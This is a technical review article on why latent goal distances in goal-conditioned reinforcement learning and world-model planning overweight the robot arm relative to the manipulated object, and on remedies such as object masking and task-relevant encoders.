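# Object-centric and task-relevant encoders as remedies for misleading latent goal distances

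## How a goal image becomes a distance

A goal image is a picture of a desired outcome, such as a closed drawer or a block on its mark, that a person gives to a robot or simulated agent in place of a written reward. The agent then needs a way to score its progress towards that outcome. Most systems pass the goal image and the current camera view through an encoder, a neural network that turns each image into a list of numbers called a latent, and use the distance between the two latents as the score. This latent goal distance can misleadingly fall while the task remains undone, often because the robot has moved its arm to the position shown in the goal image without moving the object. To address this, researchers have developed encoders that divide the scene into objects, as well as encoders and distances that keep only information relevant to the task.

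### Goals in place of rewards

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state s at each time step, takes an action a and receives a reward r. Over many trials it learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns a high total reward. A reward i steps ahead is weighted by γ^i, with γ slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less. Usually someone writes the reward by hand for a single task. Another task needs another reward, and on a real robot it may also need sensors that track the relevant object. *Model-Based Visual Planning with Self-Supervised Functional Distances* (Tian, Nair et al., 2020) calls this onerous and proposes showing the robot an example of the finished task as a simpler and more versatile way to specify the task.

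Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning makes the goal an input. The policy becomes π(s, g), so that one network can pursue many goals, and the reward becomes r(s, g). Many methods also learn a Q-function, Q(s, a, g), which estimates the total reward the agent will collect if it takes action a in state s and then pursues g as well as it can. Training pushes Q(s, a, g) towards

r(s, g) + γ · max Q(s′, a′, g),

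the reward for this step plus the discounted value of the best action a′ in the next state s′. There is a useful economy here. How the world responds to an action does not depend on the goal, so one recorded step can train the agent on any number of goals: swap in a new g and recompute the reward. But this works only if a computer can work out the reward from two images and nothing else.

### From pixels to latents

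Comparing the images pixel by pixel is the obvious method, but it works badly. *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals* (Nair, Pong and colleagues, 2018) gives the basic reason: two similar arrangements of the world can produce very different pixels. Pixel error can also stop increasing as an object moves farther from its goal. Once a small puck no longer overlaps its place in the goal image, pushing it another ten centimetres away on a plain table leaves the error about the same. Finally, large things in view, such as the robot arm, dominate the sum, and *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason for using latents instead.

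Researchers hoped that a compact summary of a scene, called a latent, would vary with the arrangement of objects in it, so that nearby latents would represent similar situations. An encoder can learn such a summary from unlabelled images, and two kinds of encoder are common.

The variational autoencoder learns by rebuilding images. Its encoder turns an image s into a Gaussian distribution over latents z, with a mean and a variance for each number. A second network, the decoder, takes a sample from that distribution and tries to reconstruct the image. Training maximises

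E[log p(s | z)] − β · KL(q(z | s) ‖ p(z)).

The left-hand term is high when the decoder reproduces the image well. The right-hand term penalises latent distributions that are far from a standard Gaussian, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and β sets the balance between the two terms. After training, the mean is used as the latent, written e(s). Because neither term depends on a task, the encoder keeps whatever helps to reconstruct pixels.

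The alternative is to take an encoder already trained on ordinary images and freeze it, so that training on the robot's data doesn't change it. The usual choice is DINOv2, a general-purpose image encoder from Meta. It divides an image into a grid of small square patches and returns one vector for each patch, plus a summary vector for the whole image. *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) feeds it images of 196 by 196 pixels and gets a grid of 14 by 14 patches with 384 numbers each, or about 75,000 numbers. Because each patch vector corresponds to a location in the image, the latent retains the layout of the scene.

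### The distance as a reward

Nair and colleagues used a variational autoencoder to build RIG (reinforcement learning with imagined goals). They knew of no earlier system that could reach a variety of goal images without a reward computed from the true state of the world. RIG first collects images with a simple exploration policy, 10,000 of them for the pushing tasks, and trains the encoder on these. Then it practises. It draws a latent at random, treats it as a goal, and tries to reach it under the reward

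r(s, g) = −‖e(s) − e(g)‖.

The bars denote Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences between the latents' corresponding entries. The reward is zero when the latents are identical and decreases as the distance between them grows. At test time, a person supplies a real goal image, which the encoder converts into the goal latent.

Nair and colleagues also tried the Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to latent numbers for which the encoder's variance is smaller. The justification is that minimising this distance amounts to maximising the probability of the goal's latent given the current image. In simulated pushing, however, it did much worse than the unweighted distance. They suspect that some variances were so small that they produced extremely large rewards, which made learning harder. The unweighted distance also led to faster learning than pixel error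 did.

The plain distance also uses weights, all set to one, in whatever units training happened to give the latent numbers. Neither these weights nor the Mahalanobis weights, which came from the encoder's statistics, are tied to the task.

On a real Sawyer robot arm, RIG pushed a puck to within 4.5 cm of its goal on average over 15 trials. Hindsight experience replay, an older method that the team adapted to use raw images and a reward based on pixel error, averaged 14.9 cm. The researchers measured these distances by hand. They had no access to the puck's true position during training, so their learning curve for the real robot shows improvement only in latent distance.

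### The distance as a planning cost

RIG uses the distance to train a policy. A planner can use the same distance with no policy at all, provided it has a world model: a network that predicts the next latent from the current latent and an action. Starting from the latent of the current view, the world model p predicts the outcome of a candidate action sequence one step at a time, ẑ(t+1) = p(ẑ(t), a(t)). The cost of the sequence is the squared distance between its predicted end, H steps on, and the goal:

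C = ‖ẑ(H) − e(g)‖².

Most of these systems use the cross-entropy method to search for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. The planner draws a few hundred action sequences from a Gaussian, and the world model predicts where each one ends. The planner keeps the sequences that end closest to the goal in latent space, refits the Gaussian to them and draws again, so later samples concentrate around better plans. After a set number of rounds, the agent carries out some or all of the planned actions, takes a new image and plans again.

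*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) draws 300 sequences per round, keeps 30, and runs up to 30 rounds, looking 25 environment steps ahead. It also obtains its encoder differently, by training it together with the predictor and without reconstructing images. The main loss is the squared error between the predicted next latent and the actual one. Giving every image the same latent would minimize this loss, so another term pushes the latents to spread out in a Gaussian distribution. The latent has only 192 numbers, and planning runs up to 48 times faster than in DINO-WM.

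In both systems, people chose the distance after the latents were learned. *LeWorldModel* trains its latents for prediction and *DINO-WM* takes them from a general image encoder, but both compare them by squared difference. *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* (2026) reports that in every world model deployed so far that predicts latents instead of pixels, people wrote the planning cost by hand after training. The cross-entropy method then minimizes that cost without checking it, so if the distance ranks a bad ending ahead of a good one, a more thorough search will find the bad ending more reliably.

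### The recurring test tasks

Four simulated benchmarks recur in this work.

- In PointMaze, the agent drives a ball through a maze to a target position, and there is no separate object to move.
- In Push-T, the agent is a dot, seen from above, that must push a T-shaped block into a target position and angle.
- In OGBench-Cube, a robot arm must pick up a cube and set it down at a target location.
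- Meta-World is a collection of tasks in which one robot arm handles various objects, and *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) uses it because exact simulator dynamics can stand in for the learned predictor, which separates bad predictions from bad scoring.

Experimenters commonly draw the start and the goal from the same recorded episode. In Maes and colleagues' tests, the goal lies 25 steps after the start and the agent has 50 steps to get there, so every goal is known to be reachable.

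The choice of encoder matters much more when there is a block to push than it does in PointMaze. Zhou and colleagues kept their method fixed and swapped the encoder. In the maze, every encoder they tried gave a success rate between 94% and 98%. On Push-T, the DINOv2 patches reached 90%, while the single DINOv2 summary vector reached 44%. Two other encoders that reduce the image to one vector also scored low. R3M, which learned from videos of people handling things, reached 42%, and a standard photo-classification network reached 20%. Zhou and colleagues attribute these lower scores to lost spatial detail. A single vector can still work if its encoder learns from the task's own data. *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors* (Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) collects published results in which LeWorldModel, which represents an image with 192 numbers, solves 96%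 of Push-T trials and DINO-WM solves 74%. DINO-WM scores lower here than in its own paper, perhaps partly because Maes and colleagues withheld the readings of the agent's position that the original version also used. On the cube, DINO-WM scores higher, at 86% compared with 74% for LeWorldModel.

### A small distance and a finished task

These percentages measure true success, based on the real positions of objects in the simulator. *LeCompass* (2026) counts a Push-T trial as solved when the combined position error of the pusher and block is below 20 pixels and the block's angle is within π/9 (20 degrees) of the goal. A cube trial succeeds once the cube comes within 4 cm of its target, even if the arm never grasped or carried it.

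The pusher's position is part of the task in Push-T, but the arm's final pose is not part of the task in OGBench-Cube. Yet in both cases the planner's cost compares the whole scene with the whole goal image. A goal image records the arm, the table and the lighting along with the object, but it doesn't show which of them matter to the person who set the goal.

Some researchers report the final latent distance alongside success, because a binary success measure does not distinguish near misses from other failures. *Joint World Action Models through Differentiable Trajectory Optimization* (2026) reports both but keeps success as its primary measure. It reports distances separately for each environment because separately trained world models may scale them differently.

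The two measures can disagree even in a very simple scene. In TwoRoom, a dot must pass through a door from one room into another, with no arm or object involved. Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, examined a reproduction of LeWorldModel in this environment. A linear probe, a simple formula fitted to read a quantity out of a latent, recovered the dot's position almost perfectly (R² of 0.992, where 1 is perfect). But the latent distance stopped rising at about 80 units of true distance and fell beyond about 120, so moving away from a distant goal could lower the cost. With goals 100 steps away, the planner failed in 37 of 50 trials, and in 26 of those the dot finished farther from the goal than it had started. You et al. mapped the cost over the same environment and found pockets of low cost far from the goal, where the dot got stuck. Quadrupling the number of candidate plans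 did not compensate for the poor distance measure.

### What a remedy has to do

A remedy for misleading distances has to keep the task's objects in the latent. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) describes encoders that avoid collapse, giving different images different latents, but still omit physical facts that planning needs. Probes can measure how much of this information a latent keeps. In Push-T, Maes and colleagues could read the block's location from LeWorldModel's latent with a correlation of 0.986, and its angle with 0.902. In OGBench-Cube, they tested three kinds of latent, including DINOv2's, and could not read the cube's orientation well from any of them. This may not affect the success rates, because the benchmark's 4 cm criterion ignores orientation, but it would matter in a task such as fitting a plug into a socket.

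A remedy must also give the objects enough weight in the distance, and a latent can pass every probe without doing so. Suppose, as a toy case, that a latent holds two numbers: the position of the object along a line, in centimetres, and five times the position of the hand. The squared distance to the goal is then

25 · (hand error)² + (object error)².

A plan that places the hand perfectly but leaves the object 8 cm off target scores 64, while one that delivers the object perfectly but leaves the hand 2 cm out of place scores 100. The planner prefers the lower score, so it chooses the plan that misplaces the object, even though both positions can be read directly from the latent.

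*FF-JEPA* (2026) measures this. It renders the same scene again with only the object moved, then with only the agent moved by the same distance, and divides the squared latent change from moving the object by that from moving the agent. A value of 1 means that an error in the object's position affects the planner's objective as much as an equal error in the agent's. The toy latent would score 0.04. Real encoders are not always that lopsided, but in a related test on nine Meta-World tasks, Sakib and colleagues found that distances computed over the whole image, without dividing it into objects, generally give more weight to the arm.

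## Why whole-image distances favour the robot over the object

A robot arm usually takes up far more of the camera image than the block, handle or button it has to move, so an error in the arm's pose tends to raise a whole-image distance more than an error in the object's position does. The arm is also the easiest thing in the scene to correct, because the motors move it directly, while the object moves only if the arm manipulates it correctly.

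### Counting patches

Suppose an encoder divides an image into 256 patches and returns a vector for each. If the hand is 5 cm from its position in the goal image, 40 patches differ from the goal, but if only the block is out of place, 4 do. If each differing patch adds 1 to the squared distance, the hand error adds ten times as much as the block error. The vectors of the block's patches would have to change about 3.2 times (the square root of ten) as much as those of the hand's patches for the two errors to add the same amount.

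A plan that puts both the hand and the block in place has a cost of 0 under any weights, so the imbalance doesn't change which outcome scores best. The weights matter when the planner has to choose between imperfect outcomes, as it often does when moving an object. Suppose the hand is already where the goal image shows it but the block is out of place, for a cost of 4. To push the block, the hand must move away from its goal position, which raises the cost to 44. Only a plan long enough to reach the block, push it into place and bring the hand back reduces the cost to 0. A planner with a shorter horizon compares 4 with 44 and leaves the arm where it is.

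### Policies that matched the robot

Mendonca, Rybkin and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering and Achieving Goals via World Models*, described this behaviour in trained policies. Their agent, LEXA (Latent Explorer Achiever), learns a world model without any task reward and then trains a policy inside that model to reach goal images. One of the two rewards they tried was the cosine similarity between the current latent s and the goal latent g:

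r = (s · g) / (‖s‖ ‖g‖).

Dividing by the lengths of the latents removes their overall scale, but the score still depends mostly on whichever part of the scene dominates the latent. The paper reports that this reward overemphasised the robot's position, which is easy to match, "yielding poor policies that ignore objects".

The success rates fit that account, since the cosine reward worked well where matching the robot was the whole task. In two scenes that contained only a robot body, with goal images showing poses, LEXA used this reward to reach 56% of the test goals with a four-legged robot and 73% with a two-legged walker. With the same reward, it reached 6% in a simulated kitchen, where an arm operates things such as a kettle, a cabinet and a light switch, and 46% in a scene with two blocks and two bins. A reward based on temporal distance, an estimate of how many steps separate two states,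 did better in the kitchen and the bins, at 38% and 69%, but worse on the two bodies, at 31% and 37%.

These results come after full training, and the two rewards differ in more than their weighting. For instance, the temporal distance has to be learned from scratch, which slows training. The comparison therefore shows the pattern but doesn't measure how large the bias towards the robot is.

### The exchange rate

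Sakib and colleagues measured the size of the bias with no policy or planner involved. They used inverse kinematics, a calculation of the joint angles that bring a robot's hand to a chosen point, to place the arm and the object independently of each other. For each task they did this in 30 configurations and computed

exchange rate = (distance caused by moving only the hand 5 cm) / (distance caused by leaving only the object off target by its success threshold).

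When the exchange rate is above 1, correcting a small hand error improves the score more than finishing the task does. The rate in the invented example is 10. *FF-JEPA* uses a ratio with the object in the numerator and moves the robot and the object by the same amount, so its numbers are not interchangeable with these exchange rates.

The measurement covered eleven Meta-World tasks. In nine, the robot has to move an object, and in two it only has to reach a position. The team compared raw pixels with four encoders: DINOv2, CLIP and SigLIP (both trained on images paired with text), and V-JEPA 2 (trained on video).

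| Representation | Median exchange rate on the nine object tasks |
|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 6.3 to 35 |
| DINOv2, SigLIP and V-JEPA 2 | roughly 2 to 14 |
| CLIP | 1.0 on the plate-sliding task, 1.9 to 16 on the other eight |

Learned features generally reduce the bias that raw pixels show, but none of the five representations favours the object on any of the nine tasks. Even CLIP's best result only counts the two errors equally. The exact values depend on the choice of a 5 cm hand error and on each task's success threshold. A somewhat smaller hand error could lower a rate of 2 to 1, but it is much less likely to do the same for rates of 14 or 35.

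The robot dominates whole-image distances partly because of its size, but also because its patches change more on average than the rest of the image. In real start and goal frames, robot patches filled about half the image and accounted for 72 to 79% of the squared distance between DINOv2 features. If they filled exactly half, the average robot patch contributed 2.6 to 3.8 times as much as the average patch elsewhere. This is unsurprising, since much of the rest is table and background that stay still. The object accounts for only part of the remaining 21 to 28%.

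### What the planner does with such a cost

The same team then tested the whole-image cost released with JEPA-WM, a published world model that encodes Meta-World images with frozen DINOv2 patches. They replaced the model's predictor with exact simulator dynamics, which ruled out prediction errors. The planner solved 0 of 72 episodes across six object tasks, including pressing a button, opening a drawer and turning a faucet. Under the same conditions, it solved 96% of episodes in a task that depends only on the arm's position. It also solved every episode of closing a drawer, perhaps because an arm moving to its final pose pushes the drawer shut.

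The distance to the goal probably contributed to the score of zero, alongside the bias. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Search or Scoring?* that in the standard Meta-World test for JEPA-WM, the goal lies 100 steps ahead, while a plan covers only about 30. No single plan can reach such a goal, so the planner has to choose between imperfect outcomes, and the weights distort that choice. The arm-only task shows that the planner can still succeed over a long horizon when only the arm matters. And when Sakib and colleagues kept the same cost function but aimed it at a demonstration frame 20 steps ahead, the planner solved 65 of the 72 episodes.

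Jia and colleagues tested nearby goals more systematically. They cut 112 short tasks out of Meta-World demonstrations, each covering the 30 steps in which the object moved most, and planned with a learned predictor. In 45 tasks the planner fully succeeded, meaning that the object and the hand both ended within 5 cm of their goals. But in 35 of the 67 failures the object was in place and only the hand was off, the opposite of what a bias towards the arm would suggest.

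Prediction explains much of this. When the researchers applied the cost to images of what really happened, a randomly chosen success had a lower cost than a randomly chosen failure 94% of the time. When they applied it to the predicted outcomes, that figure was 54%, close to chance. These results don't rule out bias in the whole-image cost, because a test that also counts the hand favours a cost that overweights it. They do show that a biased cost can still rank outcomes usefully when a plan can reach the goal.

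Push-T gave a similar result. With goals 30 steps away, the planner using DINO-WM failed in 34 of 96 episodes. In 29 of those failures, the recorded solution would have scored better than every plan the search tried, so the problem was the search rather than the cost.

### Missing or outweighed

When a badly placed object gets a low score, either the latent lacks the object's position or the distance gives that position too little weight. A different distance on the same latent can help only in the second case.

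In the Meta-World tasks, the image features encoded the object's position, but the planner's cost gave it too little weight. Sakib and colleagues fitted a linear probe to the frozen DINOv2 features behind the released cost. The probe's error in locating the object was 0.14 to 0.77 times the success threshold, small enough to tell a finished task from an unfinished one. The planner, using a cost computed from the same features, solved none of the object episodes.

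Missing information turns up in a less expected place. Hara and Suzuki (2026), in *Supervise What Decides Success*, studied a cube-stacking task in which the cube must end within 4 cm of its goal and the hand within 2 cm. They tried to read the hand's position from the latent with a linear formula. The median error was 3.2 cm for LeWorldModel, 3.1 cm for a small version of DINOv2, 2.1 cm for a large one and 4.0 cm for V-JEPA 2, all outside the tolerance. A distance can thus respond strongly to the arm as a whole and still blur the last few centimetres of its position. (A more flexible readout might find more, so "missing" here means missing to a linear formula.)

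They then trained LeWorldModel with an extra loss that made chosen positions easy to read from the latent. They split the test episodes into those that only required moving the hand and those that also required moving the cube. Before the change, the planner solved 45% of the hand-only episodes and 16% of the others. The extra loss had these effects, in percentage points:

| Position made easier to read | Hand-only episodes | Episodes that move the cube |
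|---|---|---|
| Hand | +5.9 | −8.2 |
| Cube | −7.9 | +6.8 |
| Both | +9.1 | +1.2 (not statistically significant) |

Improving results for either the hand or the cube made results for the other worse, as one would expect if the two compete for weight in the distance. The model trained on the cube alone solved fewer hand-only episodes than the original model, even though the hand's position was easier to read from its predicted latents. Poorer information about the hand therefore cannot explain the drop. But Hara and Suzuki do not establish the mechanism, and the trade-off did not appear in every task. When the task was to insert a pod into a coffee machine, training on the pod's position also improved results on hand-only episodes.

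### Three mistakes in detail

Averages like these don't show what went wrong in a particular decision. In *PhyLatent*, Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2026) examined three failed LeWorldModel runs in OGBench-Cube by restoring the simulator to the moment when the planner made its choice.

In one run, the chosen plan left the cube 10.0 cm from its goal, although the search had also evaluated a plan that would have left it 1.5 cm away and succeeded. Zeng and colleagues ran both plans and encoded the real final images, so prediction errors could not affect the comparison. The failed outcome still had the lower cost, at 207 against 345. The arm cannot have been far out of place in the successful outcome, because on a measure of the whole physical state, which included the hand and gripper as well as the cube, the success was 0.47 from the goal and the failure was 2.03. A small arm error could still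 have reversed the order if it was weighted very heavily, and the researchers say that their cases do not isolate a single cause.

In another run, the team changed only the appearance of the images, not the arm, the cube or the goal, and the planner failed. When they restored the original appearance for just the first planning step, the cube reached its goal after 21 steps. So visual features with no physical role in the task can also outweigh the object in a whole-image distance.

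The remaining mistake came from the predictor. For the real outcomes, the encoder gave the better plan a lower cost than the worse one, 81 against 227. For the predicted outcomes, the better plan had the higher cost, 55 against 2.9. A better distance between real images would not have fixed this run, because the planner could compare only predicted latents.

The researchers also estimated how common such errors are. They took an image from the cube data and compared it with two others, one from the physically nearest quarter of a sample and one from the farthest quarter. In 45.5% of these comparisons, the latent distance placed the physically farther image at least as close as the nearer one. Guessing would give about 50%. The physical measure again combined the arm and the cube, so this figure does not measure bias towards the arm. Also, because the images came from all over the dataset,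 many pairs were probably far apart, which is a problem for latent distances even in scenes with no object.

### Far from the goal, behind a wall

Singh found failures in TwoRoom, which has no arm or object, so the weighting of a robot against an object cannot explain them. Prediction error does not explain them either, because 75 steps ahead it was still only 19% of the error from assuming that nothing moved. When Singh kept the encoder and predictor but replaced the cost with the distance between positions read out of the latents, success on goals 100 steps away rose from 13 of 50 to 44 of 50. With LeWorldModel's released weights, it rose from 7 to 35.

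As in the Meta-World result, the information was present but the distance did not reflect it. The dot also has to travel farther between two positions separated by the wall than between two in the same room that are equally far apart in a straight line, because it has to go round through the door. Yet the squared latent distance was on average 4% smaller for the pairs separated by the wall. These results come from one environment and one training run per model.

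Sakib and colleagues call this loss of direction a failure of range and the bias towards the arm a failure of focus. To measure range, they took a recorded state a given number of moves from a goal, picked two neighbouring states, and checked whether the latent distance was smaller for the one with the shorter route to the goal. Chance gives a score of 0.5. In a medium-sized PointMaze, six representations scored between 0.85 and 0.98 at one move from the goal, but between 0.52 and 0.65 at six moves. Scores for raw pixels fell much as they did for the learned encoders. Ten epochs of training on a larger maze barely helped, and LeWorldModel's score at six moves rose only from 0.55 to 0.57. This suggests a general limit on comparing whole images when walls separate places that look alike.

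The latents can still preserve the layout of the rooms. You et al. made two-dimensional maps of TwoRoom latents. Methods that build a map from each latent's nearest neighbours recovered both rooms, and distances on those maps had rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.92 with physical distance. A method that preserves straight-line distances between all the latents folded the rooms onto each other and reached a correlation of just 0.32, so only short latent distances were reliable.

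In Push-T, which has no walls, the latent distance still ranked neighbouring states correctly 74% of the time at six moves from the goal. But when Sakib and colleagues judged the rankings by the block's progress alone, they were correct only 54% of the time, even though the latent contains the block's position. They attribute this to the moving pusher, which accounts for most of the change in the image.

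Making a latent distance useful over a longer range does not necessarily make it more sensitive to the object. *LiND-JEPA* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a latent in two parts, one of which follows simple linear dynamics. In TwoRoom, where a dot must pass through a door, its distance kept rising over a longer range than those of LeWorldModel and DINO-WM, which flattened out. With goals 100 steps away, it succeeded 94% of the time, compared with 22% for LeWorldModel. The gain did not carry over to Push-T, where the agent must push a block. Success there at the same separation was 11%, compared with 16% for LeWorldModel. LiND-JEPA also changes the predictor, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of the distance.

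The two failures can still occur together. In Push-T, the latent distance ranked the block's progress correctly 80% of the time close to the goal and 50% of the time at middle distances. The pusher is in view in both cases, so its share of the image cannot fully explain the drop.

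## Masking the image down to the chosen object

The most direct way to stop the arm from dominating the distance is to remove it from the images before comparing them. A mask marks the pixels that belong to a chosen object. The system turns every other pixel black, in both the current view and the goal image, encodes what remains and measures the distance between the two latents:

d = ‖e(m ⊙ x) − e(m_g ⊙ x_g)‖.

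Here x is the current image and x_g the goal image. Their masks, m and m_g, are 1 on the object's pixels and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel.

Masking removes the robot's patches, which carried most of the squared distance in the Meta-World frames that Sakib and colleagues examined. In the earlier example with 40 hand patches and 4 block patches, only the block's 4 now count, so moving the hand away to push the block no longer raises the cost. But the cost stays at 4 while the hand approaches the block, so a planner that looks only a few steps ahead gets no guidance until contact.

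### ROLL's two encoders

Wang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020), in *ROLL*, brought masks into reinforcement learning from goal images. Their system isolates the object by removing the background and the robot's arm from the image. The robot first moves its arm at random over an empty table while a fixed camera records 2,000 images. A standard background-subtraction program learns the usual range of colours at each pixel and marks anything outside that range as foreground. Only the arm moves in these images, so the team used the foreground as labels to train a network that finds the arm in any image. Once someone puts an object on the table, the foreground contains the arm and the object, and subtracting the arm leaves the object.

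This method needs no description of the object, but it treats anything new on the table as part of the goal. If there are several objects, they all stay in the masked image. The background also has to stay still. The network that finds the arm worked better when the team pasted distractors shaped like the later test objects into its training images, so the method did use some knowledge of the objects.

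ROLL then trains two variational autoencoders. The scene encoder takes the whole image, and its latent goes to the policy and the Q-function, which need to know where the arm is. The object encoder takes the masked image and reduces it to 6 numbers, which supply the goal and the reward:

r = −‖z_t − z_g‖²,

where z_t and z_g are the object latents of the current image and the goal image. During practice the agent also draws its goals from the object encoder's latents, so it doesn't spend episodes matching arm poses.

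The team compared ROLL with Skew-Fit, a successor to RIG that uses one encoder for the whole scene, and pretrained both methods' scene encoders on the same images. They ran five simulated tasks with six random seeds each. ROLL learned faster and ended with a smaller error on four of them: pushing a puck across an open table, pushing it around a hurdle in two layouts, and lifting a ball. In the hurdle tasks, the goal images show the puck in one corridor and the arm in another, and Skew-Fit's policy matched the arm's position but not the puck's. On the door-opening task, the two methods ended with similar errors, perhaps because matching the arm's pose also moves the door, as with the drawer in Meta-World.

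These results are all from simulation because the pandemic had closed the lab. On real images, the researchers could show only that their segmentation worked.

### When the arm hides the object

Masking makes the reward depend on a small set of pixels, and the arm often covers them. If it hides the puck completely, the masked image is black and its latent is the same wherever the puck is. ROLL therefore passes the object latents through an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a memory from one image to the next:

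z_t = g(ẑ_t, h_{t−1}),

where ẑ_t is the latent of the current masked image and h_{t−1} is the memory. Objects usually move smoothly and the arm usually hides them only briefly, so their recent positions are a good guide to where they are.

To train the LSTM to use its memory, the team took a recorded sequence of masked images, deleted half of the object's pixels from the image at a random step t, and penalised any change in the output:

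L = 1/(T − t + 1) · Σ ‖z_i − z*_i‖², summed from i = t to T.

The starred latents come from the damaged sequence. The sum runs to the end of the sequence, T, because the damaged image also enters the memory and could distort everything after it. A similar loss trains the object encoder on single images.

To test this, the researchers removed 85% of the puck's pixels from a frame and retrieved the undamaged frame whose latent was nearest. With the full method, the puck in the retrieved frame was about 1 cm from its true position on average. The error was 2.2 cm for an LSTM trained without the matching loss and 3.1 cm for the object encoder with no memory.

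In one hurdle layout, the arm covers much of the puck along the best path. Without the matching loss, the policy learned more slowly there and its results varied widely. Removing the LSTM as well made it learn very poorly. A variant that kept the LSTM and the matching loss but encoded the whole scene instead of the masked object did not learn at all. This is better evidence for the mask than the comparison with Skew-Fit, because Skew-Fit also lacks the LSTM.

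### Masking out the robot instead

It is easier to find the robot in an image than an arbitrary object, because its joint sensors already give its pose. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Know Thyself*, combined the joint readings with a 3D model of the robot and the calibrated position of the camera to work out which pixels the robot covers. They blacked out those pixels and scored plans by

C = λ‖r̂ − r_g‖ + ‖ô_w − o_{w,g}‖.

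Here r̂ is the predicted position of the robot's hand, ô_w is the predicted image without the robot, and r_g and o_{w,g} are the same quantities for the goal. The image term compares pixels rather than latents. A person sets the arm's weight directly through λ.

For pushing, the team set λ to 0 and started each simulated trial with the gripper already behind the block, which largely avoids the lack of guidance before contact. For picking up a block and placing it on a platform, they found the arm term useful and weighted it roughly equally with the image term. With the arm term alone, the planner positioned the arm without accounting for the block. They also supplied separate goal images for picking, lifting and placing.

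To test the cost on its own, the researchers planned 100 pushes with the simulator's exact dynamics. The robot-aware cost brought the object within 1 cm of its goal in 95% of trials, compared with 16% for ordinary pixel error. The test was hard for pixel error because the goal images showed no robot, and moving the arm out of view lowered the error more than moving the object did. The gap was much smaller with learned models, the original robot and a looser threshold of 5 cm, where the robot-aware cost succeeded in 92 of 100 pushes and pixel error in 86.

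The mask helped most when the robot changed. The team trained on one kind of arm and planned for a different arm in the real world, with no further training. The system with pixel error succeeded in 0 of 30 pushes, and the robot-aware system succeeded in 22. Changing only the cost function gave 6 successes, so much of the improvement also depended on the prediction model, which had been trained with the robot blacked out.

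A cost function that ignores the robot's pixels rewards plans that hide objects behind the robot. If a misplaced object covers 100 pixels, 200 pixels differ from the goal image, 100 where the object is and 100 where it should be. When the gripper covers the object, only the 100 where it should be still count. Hu and colleagues identified this risk but saw no trouble from it, because their search was strong enough to find the plans that moved the object, which had an even lower cost. Adding a second camera raised success at pick-and-place on an unfamiliar simulated robot from 8 of 20 to 14 of 20.

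Removing only the robot from the image leaves in objects that have nothing to do with the task. *CriticHack* (2026) addressed this for Robometer, a model that scores images of a robot carrying out a written instruction. After each attempt, the researchers copied the simulator's state, moved the objects not named in the instruction back to where they had started, and scored newly rendered images. In one stacking layout, Robometer's ordinary reward had reinforced stacking the wrong object. Training on the corrected images raised success there from 19% to 82%. Withholding the reward whenever an unnamed object moved did not work on a drawer task, because successful attempts also nudged the other drawers.

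### Frozen features inside a mask

ROLL trained its object encoder on masked images. *DOCK* (2026) found that a simpler method, averaging a frozen encoder's features over the object's pixels, gives a poor measure of distance. With DINOv3 features and no arm in view, the averaged features correlated at only 0.346 with true distance. The same averaging with an encoder and readout trained for the purpose reached 0.915.

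An average over the object's pixels probably describes mostly its appearance, which changes little as the object slides across a table. ROLL's object encoder, however, has to reconstruct the masked image, so its latent has to encode where the object is.

The weakness carried over to planning. On 21 tasks with no arm in view, costs based on frozen features solved at most 9 and left the object 30 cm or more from its goal on average. Costs computed from mask geometry solved at most 10. The trained cost solved 15, as many as an oracle cost. Five of its six failures were tasks that the oracle also failed, which suggests the planner was at fault. In the sixth, the object was hidden in the goal image, and the trained cost gave no score. A memory like ROLL's would not help here, because a single goal image has no earlier frames.

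### The size of the mask as a reward

Shahriar, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Object Masks as Goal Representations for Visual Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, dropped both the goal image and the latent distance. They mounted the camera near the robot's hand and at every step drew a box around the target, filled in white on a black image. The policy received this mask as an extra channel alongside the camera image. As the hand approaches the object, the box grows, so its size can serve as a reward. If R′ is the fraction of the image that the box covers, the reward is

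R = 2/(1 + e^(−10R′)) − 1.

The reward is 0.05 when the box covers 1% of the image, 0.46 at 10% and 0.99 at 50%. It rises fastest when the box is small, which is when the agent most needs to notice progress. The reward depends on the camera moving with the robot, because with a fixed camera the box would not grow as the hand approached the object.

In simulation, agents given the mask reached the target in 99.9% of trials, both for the 15 training objects and for 5 new ones. Agents given the target's exact 3D position succeeded in 98.9% of trials with the training objects and 98.8% with the new ones. These results support using the mask to indicate the target, but they don't show whether the mask can also supply the reward, because both groups trained on a reward based on true distance. In a separate comparison, agents rewarded according to the size of the mask learned more steadily than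 agents rewarded for true distance, and needed about as many steps to reach the target.

The methods differed more when the task was to pick objects up. The robot had to grasp one of six objects and lift it 30 cm, and the team trained each method with 11 random seeds. Nine seeds exceeded 90% success with mask goals and the mask reward, compared with two with 3D positions and a distance reward. In the failed runs, the hand hovered near the object without grasping it because the distance reward gave no incentive to line up the fingers.

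The mask reward did give one, because it counted only when the mask lay in a region the designers had chosen between the fingers. The full reward also included a bonus for contact, triggered by touch sensors, and a term for height. Once both fingers touched the object, the system blanked the mask, so the mask played no part in the lift.

### Rewards from false detections

In simulation the box can come from the object's true position, but a real robot needs a detector. Shahriar and colleagues trained a Franka arm from scratch to reach stationary objects on a table (a red block, a baseball, an artificial pear or a pair of glasses). They tried two detectors that find objects from a text prompt, Detic and Grounding DINO (unrelated to the DINOv2 goal distances). The arm learned to reach the objects within 60,000 steps with Detic but failed with Grounding DINO, which often drew boxes where the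 target was not. The agent pursued the reward from those boxes.

Each run lasted 100,000 steps, and an episode ended when the arm reached its target or after 100 steps if it did not. The run with Detic contained 3,328 episodes, averaging about 30 steps each. The run with Grounding DINO contained 1,000, as expected if the arm almost never reached its target within the limit.

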